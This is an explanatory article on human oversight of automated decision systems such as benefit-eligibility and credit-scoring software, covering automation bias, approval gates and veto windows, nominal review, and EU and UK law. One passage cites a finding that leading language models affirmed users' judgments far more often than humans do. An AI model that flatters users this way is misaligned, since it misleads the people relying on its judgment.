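# Tools of human oversight in automated decision systems and how they are documented

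## What human oversight of automated decisions is meant to do

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning people to monitor software that makes, or helps make, decisions about individuals, and giving them the power to change or stop its output. Welfare agencies use such software to check who qualifies for a benefit, banks use it to score loan applicants, and employers use it to sort job applications. Some of these programs use machine learning to derive their rules from past data, while others apply rules written by hand. Hand-written rules can also do a lot of harm, for example when a rule refuses every claim above an income limit and the income figure in the file is wrong.

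Officials and vendors often respond to concerns about automated decision systems by saying there is a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of this habit, points out that they usually don't explain what the human does. It adds that some laws give organisations a reason to use the phrase, because certain protections apply only to fully automated decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that people oversee a system to reduce its risks to a sufficient degree, and that they do so effectively if harm becomes less likely or less severe. It also treats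 oversight as deliberate. A clerk who happens to notice a wrong refusal has done something useful, but the office has no oversight until it gives someone the job of catching such errors, with the training and authority to do it.

### Terms and a running example

An invented benefits office will serve as the example from here on. Its software decides 10,000 claims a year, or about 40 every working day, by comparing each claimant's form with tax and payroll records. A small team of reviewers oversees it. The basic terms, applied to this office, are these:

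- An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that makes a decision about a person or produces a score or recommendation on which somebody bases one. Example: the office's program refuses a claim because payroll records show earnings above the limit.
- A decision-support system is an automated decision system whose output goes to a person who formally makes the decision. Example: the program marks the claim "probably ineligible" and an officer signs the refusal.
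- A reviewer is the person assigned to check the system's outputs, whatever their job title. Example: a benefits officer who spends Tuesdays on the refusal queue.
- An override is a reviewer's replacement of the system's output with a different decision. Example: the officer pays a claim that the program refused. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for, or despite, contrary evidence. Example: the officer signs the refusal although a letter in the file shows that the claimant lost the job in March.

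The EDPS defines an "operator" as someone with proper training and enough authority to override. The term "reviewer" implies neither, since a reviewer's actual authority is one of the things an outsider would want to find out.

The first two terms can also overlap in practice. A decision-support system leaves the final word to a person, but if that person accepts the output mainly because a computer produced it, the result is the same as if the computer had decided. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, not the provider that develops it) to treat the system as if it ran on its own. It also matters whether a refusal waits for an officer's signature or goes out unless an officer stops it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this as the difference between a gate and a switch.

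Automation bias entered the research literature through aviation. It leads people to miss problems because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people carry out a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who worked without it did better.

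The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later experiment that measured the effect in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but with a wrong suggestion they were still wrong more than half the time. Because the product did not exist, the study measured how doctors respond to what they believe is AI advice, and its percentages do not transfer to real clinical tools.

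Reviewers can also agree with a machine for reasons other than trust. The EDPS notes that some avoid overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Better training might reduce automation bias, but it will do little for reviewers who correctly believe that disagreeing with the system is bad for their careers.

### What people expect oversight to deliver

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in an automated process, including slowing the process down and protecting jobs. Another is simply to show that somebody has done something, and they suspect that many people "in the loop" today serve only that purpose. For decisions about individuals, oversight is most often expected to catch errors, handle unusual cases, prevent discrimination, keep someone answerable, and give the affected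 person somebody to appeal to.

The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MiDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and began to seize wages and tax refunds when they didn't reply, all without an employee's involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had been involved. That gap suggests that reviewers helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and review that still leaves 44% of findings wrong is hardly a safeguard. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. That will help only if the person has the evidence, enough time to read it, and the power to change the result before the state seizes any money.

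Unusual cases are different because the software may have applied its rule correctly. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. That assumption is reasonable for nearly everyone but wrong for a practising Jehovah's Witness. In the benefits office, the equivalent might be a claimant whose income exceeds the limit only because a former employer paid a year of arrears in one month. A reviewer needs discretion as well as information to handle such a case, and the case has to reach the reviewer. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because even a system that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers gave it a way to hand the case over. However, if reviewers use their discretion to tailor every decision, the office loses the consistency that was one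 reason for buying the software.

Discrimination is hard to see in a single file. An officer could read a hundred refusals, find each one defensible, and never learn that the office refuses one ethnic group twice as often as another with similar incomes. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues distinguish two risks of software that matches applicants to jobs, a bad individual match and long-term discrimination across many matches. Someone has to look at the totals and have the authority to get the system retrained or redesigned. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and separate it from real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they cause harm. They add that overseers can have their own biases, so adding a reviewer may make the pattern worse.

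Answerability is easy to get wrong because it seems to require only a name. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Someone without these becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", blamed for something they could not control. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the habit of blaming the nearest person with the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified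 version of the system. The benefits office faces a milder form of the same choice. The officer who signs refusals is the easiest person to name, but the manager who bought the software, set the officer's daily quota and could switch the program off has far more influence over how many refusals are wrong.

An appeal comes after the decision and only if the claimant asks for one. The claimant needs reasons, to know what to dispute, and then a person who will look at the case afresh. Crootof and colleagues observe that someone who only has to justify a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it but not the ability to change it, whereas someone who corrects errors must be able to change it. An office that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will miss many of them, because some people never appeal. Claimants who are ill, confused or short of time are probably over-represented in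 that group.

One arrangement cannot serve all five aims equally well. Suppose the benefits office has its reviewers examine a random sample of last month's decisions. A large enough sample gives a good estimate of the error rate and may reveal a discriminatory pattern. But the claimants have already received their refusals, and those outside the sample get no check. The EDPS raises both drawbacks about sampling in general. If the reviewers instead read every refusal before it goes out, each claimant gets some protection, but the reviewers have less time per file and no view of the decisions as a whole. Crootof and colleagues accordingly urge lawmakers to state which role they want the human to play. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the human is fulfilling that role.

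### Bainbridge's argument

All of this assumes that people can check the software. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stayed on to monitor them and step in when something went wrong.

Bainbridge starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must monitor the rest. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills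 also fade with disuse, so the person who must take over in an emergency is out of practice just when the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Bainbridge considered it a more serious irony that operators must check the work of a computer installed because it does the job better than they do. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more exactly, so no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgment was too weak for the task, it is unclear why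 anyone should trust it to identify the unacceptable results.

She saw two partial remedies, though both give up some of what automation saves. Designers could make the computer decide in a way and at a speed the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Organisations could also pay for regular practice. She thought operators of the most successful systems might need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene.

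The points about attention and skill probably apply to a benefits office, where a caseworker may click "agree" on 300 refusals in a row, and a recruit who has never assessed a claim from scratch has no earlier skill to draw on.

The rest of Bainbridge's argument applies less well to claims. A claim can usually wait a day, unlike a problem in a reactor. More importantly, the reviewer can phone the claimant or read the letter in the file, and so learn things the software never had. The task Bainbridge calls impossible is checking a computer's own calculation, so her argument is strongest where the reviewer sees only the same data as the program.

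Her premise that the machine does the job better can also be wrong, as it was with MiDAS. Human review can then catch errors, but it is a poor substitute for working software. The EDPS objects to treating reviewers as a safety net for defective systems, because flawed programs often make subtle errors that even well-trained people miss, and because an organisation that relies on its reviewers may test the software less thoroughly.

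### Three separate questions

Disputes about oversight often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether an oversight tool exists, whether the organisation describes it accurately, and whether it changes the decisions people receive. An oversight tool is a specific device or procedure through which a person can prevent, change, stop or reverse an automated output. A benefits office might have a working override button and tell the public that officers review every refusal, when they actually open one file in ten. Its description would be false, yet the office could still correct more mistakes than one that describes its procedure accurately but whose officers approve every automated output.

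Gaube and colleagues set out three levels of effective human oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person must spot a bad output that looks like any other. In synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that human and machine together outperform either one alone.

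Each question needs different evidence. Legal texts, manuals and the software itself can show that a tool exists, or at least that somebody requires one. Public records and surveys show how organisations describe their oversight, but checking those descriptions against practice requires system logs, interviews with staff, audits or court cases. For outcomes, formal models can show the conditions under which a reviewer would improve decisions, and controlled experiments can show whether people catch errors that researchers planted, though under artificial conditions. Data from deployed systems come from real decisions but are harder to interpret. If the office's reviewers override 2 refusals in 100, an outsider cannot tell from that rate alone whether the software is nearly always right or the reviewers are not reading the files.

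## Which arrangements count as oversight tools

Oversight tools differ most in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. One benefits office might send refusals only after an officer signs them, while another sends them unless an officer objects. Both can truthfully tell the public that an officer is able to stop a refusal. But when the officer is ill, claimants at the first office wait for an answer, while claimants at the second get refusals that nobody has read.

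### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux base their classification of gates and switches on this difference. They complain that people use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements, such as a person who labels training examples for a learning program and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They define a person as in the loop, and therefore a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision that takes effect without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, and therefore a switch, if the process produces decisions by default without them, but they can step in to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself.

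Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published an influential scale of automation in 2000 that ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. This difference is easy to miss because it is only one step on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the kind of role the person has.

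A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, even when it has become routine. An officer who clicks "approve" on 300 refusals without opening a file is still a necessary link, because no refusal would go out without the clicks. The classification describes a person's position in the process, not how well they do the job. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for a switch who is also systematically prepared and is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce risks substantially. They conclude that a person in the role of overseer is never a necessary link in the chain, and they interpret Article 14 of the EU's AI Act accordingly.

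By this reasoning, an officer who reads every file and withholds her signature from bad refusals is, as a signatory, part of the process and not its overseer, even though she gives claimants exactly the protection they want. Baum and Laux allow that one person can hold both roles, but they consider this risky because somebody who keeps a process running has less critical distance from it. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at overall patterns. For an inventory of tools, it is simpler to count the signature requirement, since withholding a signature does prevent a refusal, and to ask separately whether officers use it with any judgment.

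The labels also apply to one decision at a time. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in emergencies too quickly for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, and can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. A benefits office might likewise require a signature for refusals but not for reduced payments. A claimant who is told that there is a human in the loop therefore learns little without knowing which decision this refers to.

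### When the person acts

People can oversee an automated decision system at three different times. A person can intervene during a decision, before the output takes effect, which Baum and Laux call synchronous oversight. If an office holds a week's refusals for review on Friday, the review is still synchronous, because an officer can stop each letter before it goes out. A person can also read logs or audit files after a decision and correct how the system behaves in future (asynchronous oversight). Finally, a person can set limits on the system in advance (anticipatory oversight). A manager might bar it from refusing anyone whose tax record is more than a year old.

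Setting limits in advance resembles ordinary software design, so Baum and Laux count it as oversight only when the limits apply to a live process in a particular setting and people can revise them after seeing the results. A manager who reads the quarterly figures and tightens the rule on old tax records meets these conditions, but a programmer who fixed an income threshold years ago in code that nobody can now change does not. Baum and Laux expect this kind of control to remain workable where systems act too fast or too often for anyone to check individual outputs.

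Appeals don't fit neatly into these three timings. An appeal comes after the refusal but can change it, whereas asynchronous oversight, as Baum and Laux define it, changes only later decisions. One option is to treat each appeal as a new decision process in which the appeal officer is a gate, since there is no new decision until the officer makes one.

Some oversight has no visible effect. If a monitor watches a day's refusals go out and rightly stops none, claimants receive the same letters they would have received without a monitor. Baum and Laux point out that the monitoring still has value, because the monitor would have stopped a defective refusal.

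### Eight tools and how they become nominal

The table lists eight oversight tools as they might appear in the benefits office. An approval gate is a step at which nothing takes effect until a person acts.

| Tool | Who acts, and when | What the person needs to see | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A reviewer, before a refusal goes out | The whole file and the program's grounds | Whether this refusal takes effect |
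| Veto window | A reviewer, in a fixed period before refusals go out automatically | The list of pending refusals and the files behind them | Any pending refusal, by blocking it |
| Override | A reviewer, before or after the decision takes effect | Evidence for a different result | The result of one claim |
| Stop control | A manager or senior reviewer, at any time | Signs of widespread error, such as a sudden jump in refusals | All further outputs, or all of one type |
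| Referral of uncertain cases | A specialist, after the program passes on a claim it cannot settle | Why the program could not settle it, and evidence from outside the records | The referred claim |
| Second independent reviewer | Another officer, alongside or after the first | The same evidence, ideally without the first officer's conclusion | The first officer's decision |
| Sampling of past decisions | An auditor, weeks or months later | A representative selection of files and totals by group | The rules or the software, and sampled claims if the office reopens them |
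| Reconsideration on request | An officer new to the case, after the claimant asks | The original reasons and the claimant's account | The claimant's own decision |

Any of these tools can become nominal, meaning the review exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the output. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden hazards in AI systems, people may be formally "in the loop" but lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to oversee anything. It recommends explicit tests of reviewers' power instead of a bare claim that a human is involved. The criteria for such a test depend on the tool.

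Approval gates fail mostly because there are too many cases to review carefully. No claim can proceed without a signature, so careful reading lengthens the queue, and managers who see the queue will press officers to sign faster. A gate also gives the officer less power than it seems to. If the officer can only sign or not sign, withholding a signature leaves the claimant with neither a refusal nor any money, so the officer also needs the power to override the system's decision.

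A veto window weakens oversight when it closes before the officer can check every decision. Suppose the program produces a daily batch of ten refusals, each takes half an hour to check, and the letters go out after two hours. One officer can check only four in that time. The other six go out unread, but the office can still report that the officer had the opportunity to veto all ten.

Staff may not use an override even when the software allows it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category. The EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from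 above.

A stop control fails most plainly when its button does nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this a pseudo-option in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. The second problem is more likely in a benefits office, where nobody can process 40 claims a day by hand, so the manager who could switch the program off never will. Narrower controls are easier to use. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital's clinical lead suspends an AI tool only for the affected types of case, and radiologists can keep using it for the rest.

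Referral depends on the program identifying cases it can't handle reliably. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should refer claims to a person when income records conflict with declared income or when there is undocumented hardship. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal method, conformal prediction, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has a single answer, the software decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people decide more accurately when they choose from such a set.

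When the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse", a set with both answers always includes the correct one. If the software always proposes at least one answer, every error that the guarantee permits therefore falls among the claims it decides alone. With 10,000 claims a year and a 95% guarantee, that could be up to 500 wrongly decided claims, none of which is referred to a person. The office needs another tool, such as sampling, to find them.

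A second reviewer can work in sequence, confirming or challenging the first officer's decision, or in parallel, without knowing that decision. The EDPS notes that parallel review keeps the first judgment from influencing the second. But if both officers have seen the program's "probably ineligible", neither is judging independently of the program. Baum and Laux describe a deeper dependence, in which an intensive-care clinician's sense of which patients are in danger has formed through long use of an early-warning system. Even when overriding an alert, the clinician may still be judging by the system's criteria. A second reviewer may also make the first one less careful. When Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between its two designated overseers.

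Sampling is oversight in name only when nobody acts on the findings. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who reviewed past conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students on a university statistics course. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before it affected students, so the feedback changed the assistant only once in three months. The tutors stayed unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers improved the interface. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing link between feedback and system is a problem with the oversight rather than the interface. An auditor whose monthly reports nobody reads is in the same position, though a study of eight tutors on one course cannot show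 how common this is.

Reconsideration on request fails if the officer looks only at the data the program already used, or reruns the program and reports the same answer. An officer may also explain a refusal without having the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues observe that if the officer doesn't understand the grounds for the output, such an explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

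### Aids to oversight

Descriptions of oversight often include explanations, confidence scores, logs, dashboards and training, but none of these changes a decision until somebody acts on it. Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring from intervention and treat supporting technology as an optional part of oversight. A reviewer may find from a log that the program wrongly refused 60 claims, but the claimants gain nothing unless someone can reopen their cases. An officer with no log or explanation can still phone a claimant, learn that the payroll record is out of date, and pay the claim.

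The same feature can be an aid in one office and part of an oversight tool in another. A confidence score printed beside a refusal is an aid. If the office sends every refusal with a score below 70% to an officer before the refusal takes effect, the score is part of a referral procedure. Whoever chose the 70% threshold also decided how many claimants will have a person look at their case.

Aids matter because reviewers will not override an output they have no reason to doubt. Gaube and colleagues say that the relevant information must be available and that reviewers must notice it and interpret it correctly. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows what can happen when people have plenty of power to intervene but bad information. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, no instrument showed whether water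 covered the reactor core, and the staff then took actions that uncovered the core.

Some aids are meant to keep reviewers alert. The EDPS describes software for airport X-ray screening that inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefits office could do something similar with invented claims that contain a known error. It could also have officers record their own view of a claim before they see the program's. Sterz and colleagues explain that a score seen first can act as an anchor, drawing attention to whatever fits it. They add that making people think for themselves first partly counters this, although people like such systems less.

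An aid can also make oversight worse. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation may give reviewers false confidence in a flawed output, and researchers have tested this effect in experiments.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A complete set of tools and aids still does not guarantee that a reviewer will reduce harm. Sterz and colleagues start from risk reduction as the main aim of oversight and ask what a person needs to achieve it. They propose four conditions:

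- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Mere observers lack it. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied it, according to the EDPS.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
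- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Someone who overrides a university admissions program because it ranked people of colour highly has the wrong intentions.

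The EDPS restates self-control as "agency", which reviewers can also lose if they fear the consequences of an override. "Freedom to act" covers both self-control and agency.

Sterz and colleagues also define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

Two versions of the benefits office illustrate the conditions. Both use the same program, which proposes ten refusals a day, and both have an approval gate, an override and an appeals procedure.

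In the version that counts as an oversight tool, two officers share the ten refusals and spend about an hour on each. They see the payroll data, the rule the program applied and the claimant's letters, and they can phone the claimant. When an officer changes "refuse" to "pay", the payment goes out. Officers don't need permission to disagree with the program, and they do other work for part of the day so that they stay attentive. Their manager assesses them by checking whether a sample of their decisions was right.

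In the version that fails, one officer clears all ten refusals in an hour. The screen shows only a name, a score and the word "ineligible". If the officer changes a result, a nightly data transfer restores the program's answer, so the override is a pseudo-option. The officer must write a report for every override but not for an approval, and earns a bonus for emptying the queue by noon. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to have to justify an override may let a wrong output stand.

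Fixing one fault would not be enough to make oversight work in this office. If technicians fixed the data transfer, the officer would have real power but still only six minutes per claim and no letters to read. If the office then supplied the letters and more time, the bonus would still reward approving refusals quickly. An outsider who saw only the two offices' lists of tools could not tell the offices apart.

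Sterz and colleagues defend the conditions by argument, without measuring how reviewers perform. They require "sufficient" power and knowledge and accept that what is sufficient varies with the context. They regard this vagueness as a virtue, but it means that anyone could say after any failure that something was insufficient. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing an office that fails them than for predicting how many errors an office that meets them will catch. Baum and Laux, Gaube and colleagues, and Faas and colleagues take a similar view, but their agreement is not strong confirmation because Kevin Baum is an author of all four works.

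### The reviewer's purpose and surroundings

The four conditions assume that the person is there to reduce risk, but several of the nine reasons Crootof and colleagues list for involving a human have nothing to do with better decisions. A rule that a human must approve each high-speed financial trade would slow trading down even if the human never rejected one. Some people serve as an interface, like the customer service representative who enters a caller's details into a program and translates its jargon. Members of a profession may also want to keep their jobs, though Crootof and colleagues point out that protecting doctors' jobs doesn't benefit patients if the protected doctors injure more of them.

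Dignity is a harder case because some people hold that a human's involvement itself shows respect for the person affected, so even an officer with little power has some value. In a weaker version of the argument, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the human matters because they can consider individual circumstances and let the person contest the decision. This version requires an officer who can act on what the person says.

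This account adds to a list of tools by giving each one a purpose. A sign-off that never changes a refusal corrects errors in name only, but it may still serve the purpose of slowing the office down. The account's terms need translating, because Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, which can include people whom Baum and Laux place on the loop.

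Crootof and colleagues also warn against what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Designers who give each task to the supposedly better party expect the strengths to add up, but the human can slow the program down and make its results less consistent through bias. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways such set-ups fail, supports this from the technical side, arguing that the failures are often outside the human's control.

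Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and the people affected. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law arises through social interaction and is not simply an individual skill. For example, an officer learns which payroll records are unreliable partly by talking to colleagues. Banks fears that a precise-looking score will make such conversations seem unnecessary.

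The relational view raises questions that an inventory of tools would miss: whom a puzzled officer can ask, whether a correction reaches the people who maintain the software, and whether officers ever hear from claimants. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues valued a new feature for sharing cases with one another and wanted a similar connection with students, which partly supports this view. But Banks's essay is an opinion piece and does not test whether closer relationships reduce errors. She cites a finding that leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did. That finding concerns AI models that converse with their users, so it is weak evidence about a program that scores benefit claims.

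Closer relationships may also reduce independence. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux to build distrust into oversight, for example by rotating auditors so they do not come to share the interests of the organisation or its supplier. A benefits office could try to have both close relationships and independence by letting officers discuss difficult claims with each other and with the developers, and giving the monthly sample to someone who took no part in those discussions.

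## How the law tells real review from nominal review

Legislators began requiring human involvement in automated decisions well before they defined it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) sorted 41 documents from around the world by how much they require of the human. They included 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect.

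The least demanding approach restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means. Twenty documents, all laws or bills, take this approach, and many copy the EU's data protection law. Twelve also let the affected person ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

In fourteen documents, a person must keep discretion over the result. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The fourteen include all ten documents about American risk scores. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to predict which children the authorities will later remove from home, and its officials answered critics by stressing that supervisors had "full discretion" over which reports to investigate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how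 much weight to give them.

The most demanding approach requires the human's role to be "meaningful". Only seven documents take this approach, and two of those are laws or bills. Green found the documents by searching legislation, research and news, so the counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide.

Green finds fault with all three approaches. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because someone such as a judge or social worker already makes the final decision in them. Read literally, these restrictions also stop applying as soon as an organisation adds any human to the process. Formally giving people discretion does not mean that they will use it well. None of the seven documents precisely defined "meaningful" involvement, though together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it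 works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. Green would prefer agencies to justify an algorithm and its oversight publicly before they adopt it.

Several legislatures and regulators have written definitions of real review since 2022, so Green's criticism that the law lacked them is now partly out of date. Green also argues that reviewers who meet such a definition may still not improve decisions, a question that experiments can settle but legal drafting cannot.

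### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

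If the benefits office lets its program refuse claims without an officer, it would probably need a law that authorises the practice, because a refusal has legal effects. If an officer really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the office owes the claimant none of the article's safeguards.

In joint guidance in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidance, a decision still counts as solely automated if the reviewer routinely applies the program's results without influencing them. The guidance does not bind courts, but Amsterdam's appeal court used much the same reasoning in 2023 about Uber's dismissal of drivers.

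In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that does not make loan decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the scores to lenders. An applicant whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

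The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads to a refusal. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

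The ruling weakens the protection that a signature gives to an organisation. If the benefits office bought eligibility scores from a contractor and its officers nearly always followed them, the contractor could be the one making automated decisions, whoever signed the letters. But the ruling does not define "strongly", and a high rate of agreement cannot settle the matter by itself.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of systems put to listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, even if an official takes every final decision. Systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work, are exempt unless they profile people. The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only apply rules written by humans. The benefits office could therefore fall outside the Act if its program refuses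 claims using a hand-written income rule, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

Article 14 of the Act is mainly addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

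- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that it is disproportionate. In Baum and Laux's terms, the rule creates a gate, but it does not require the second person to check the match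 without knowing what the first concluded.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public authorities also have registration duties.

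The two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They cover daily working conditions less well. Neither sets a minimum time for reviewing each case, even if the provider supplies a clear screen and a working override and the deployer trains the reviewers. "Support" might include enough time, but a deployer could also take it to mean a help desk.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an AI Act amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the GDPR, but in November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording the GDPR's Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company treat automation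 as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute a phrase that EU authorities used only in guidance. When organisations assess whether involvement is meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far they used profiling to reach the decision.

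Parliament also relaxed the restrictions that depend on this test. Organisations may now make most of their significant decisions by machine, as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Someone claiming a disability benefit might therefore have stronger protection against automation than someone claiming an unemployment benefit.

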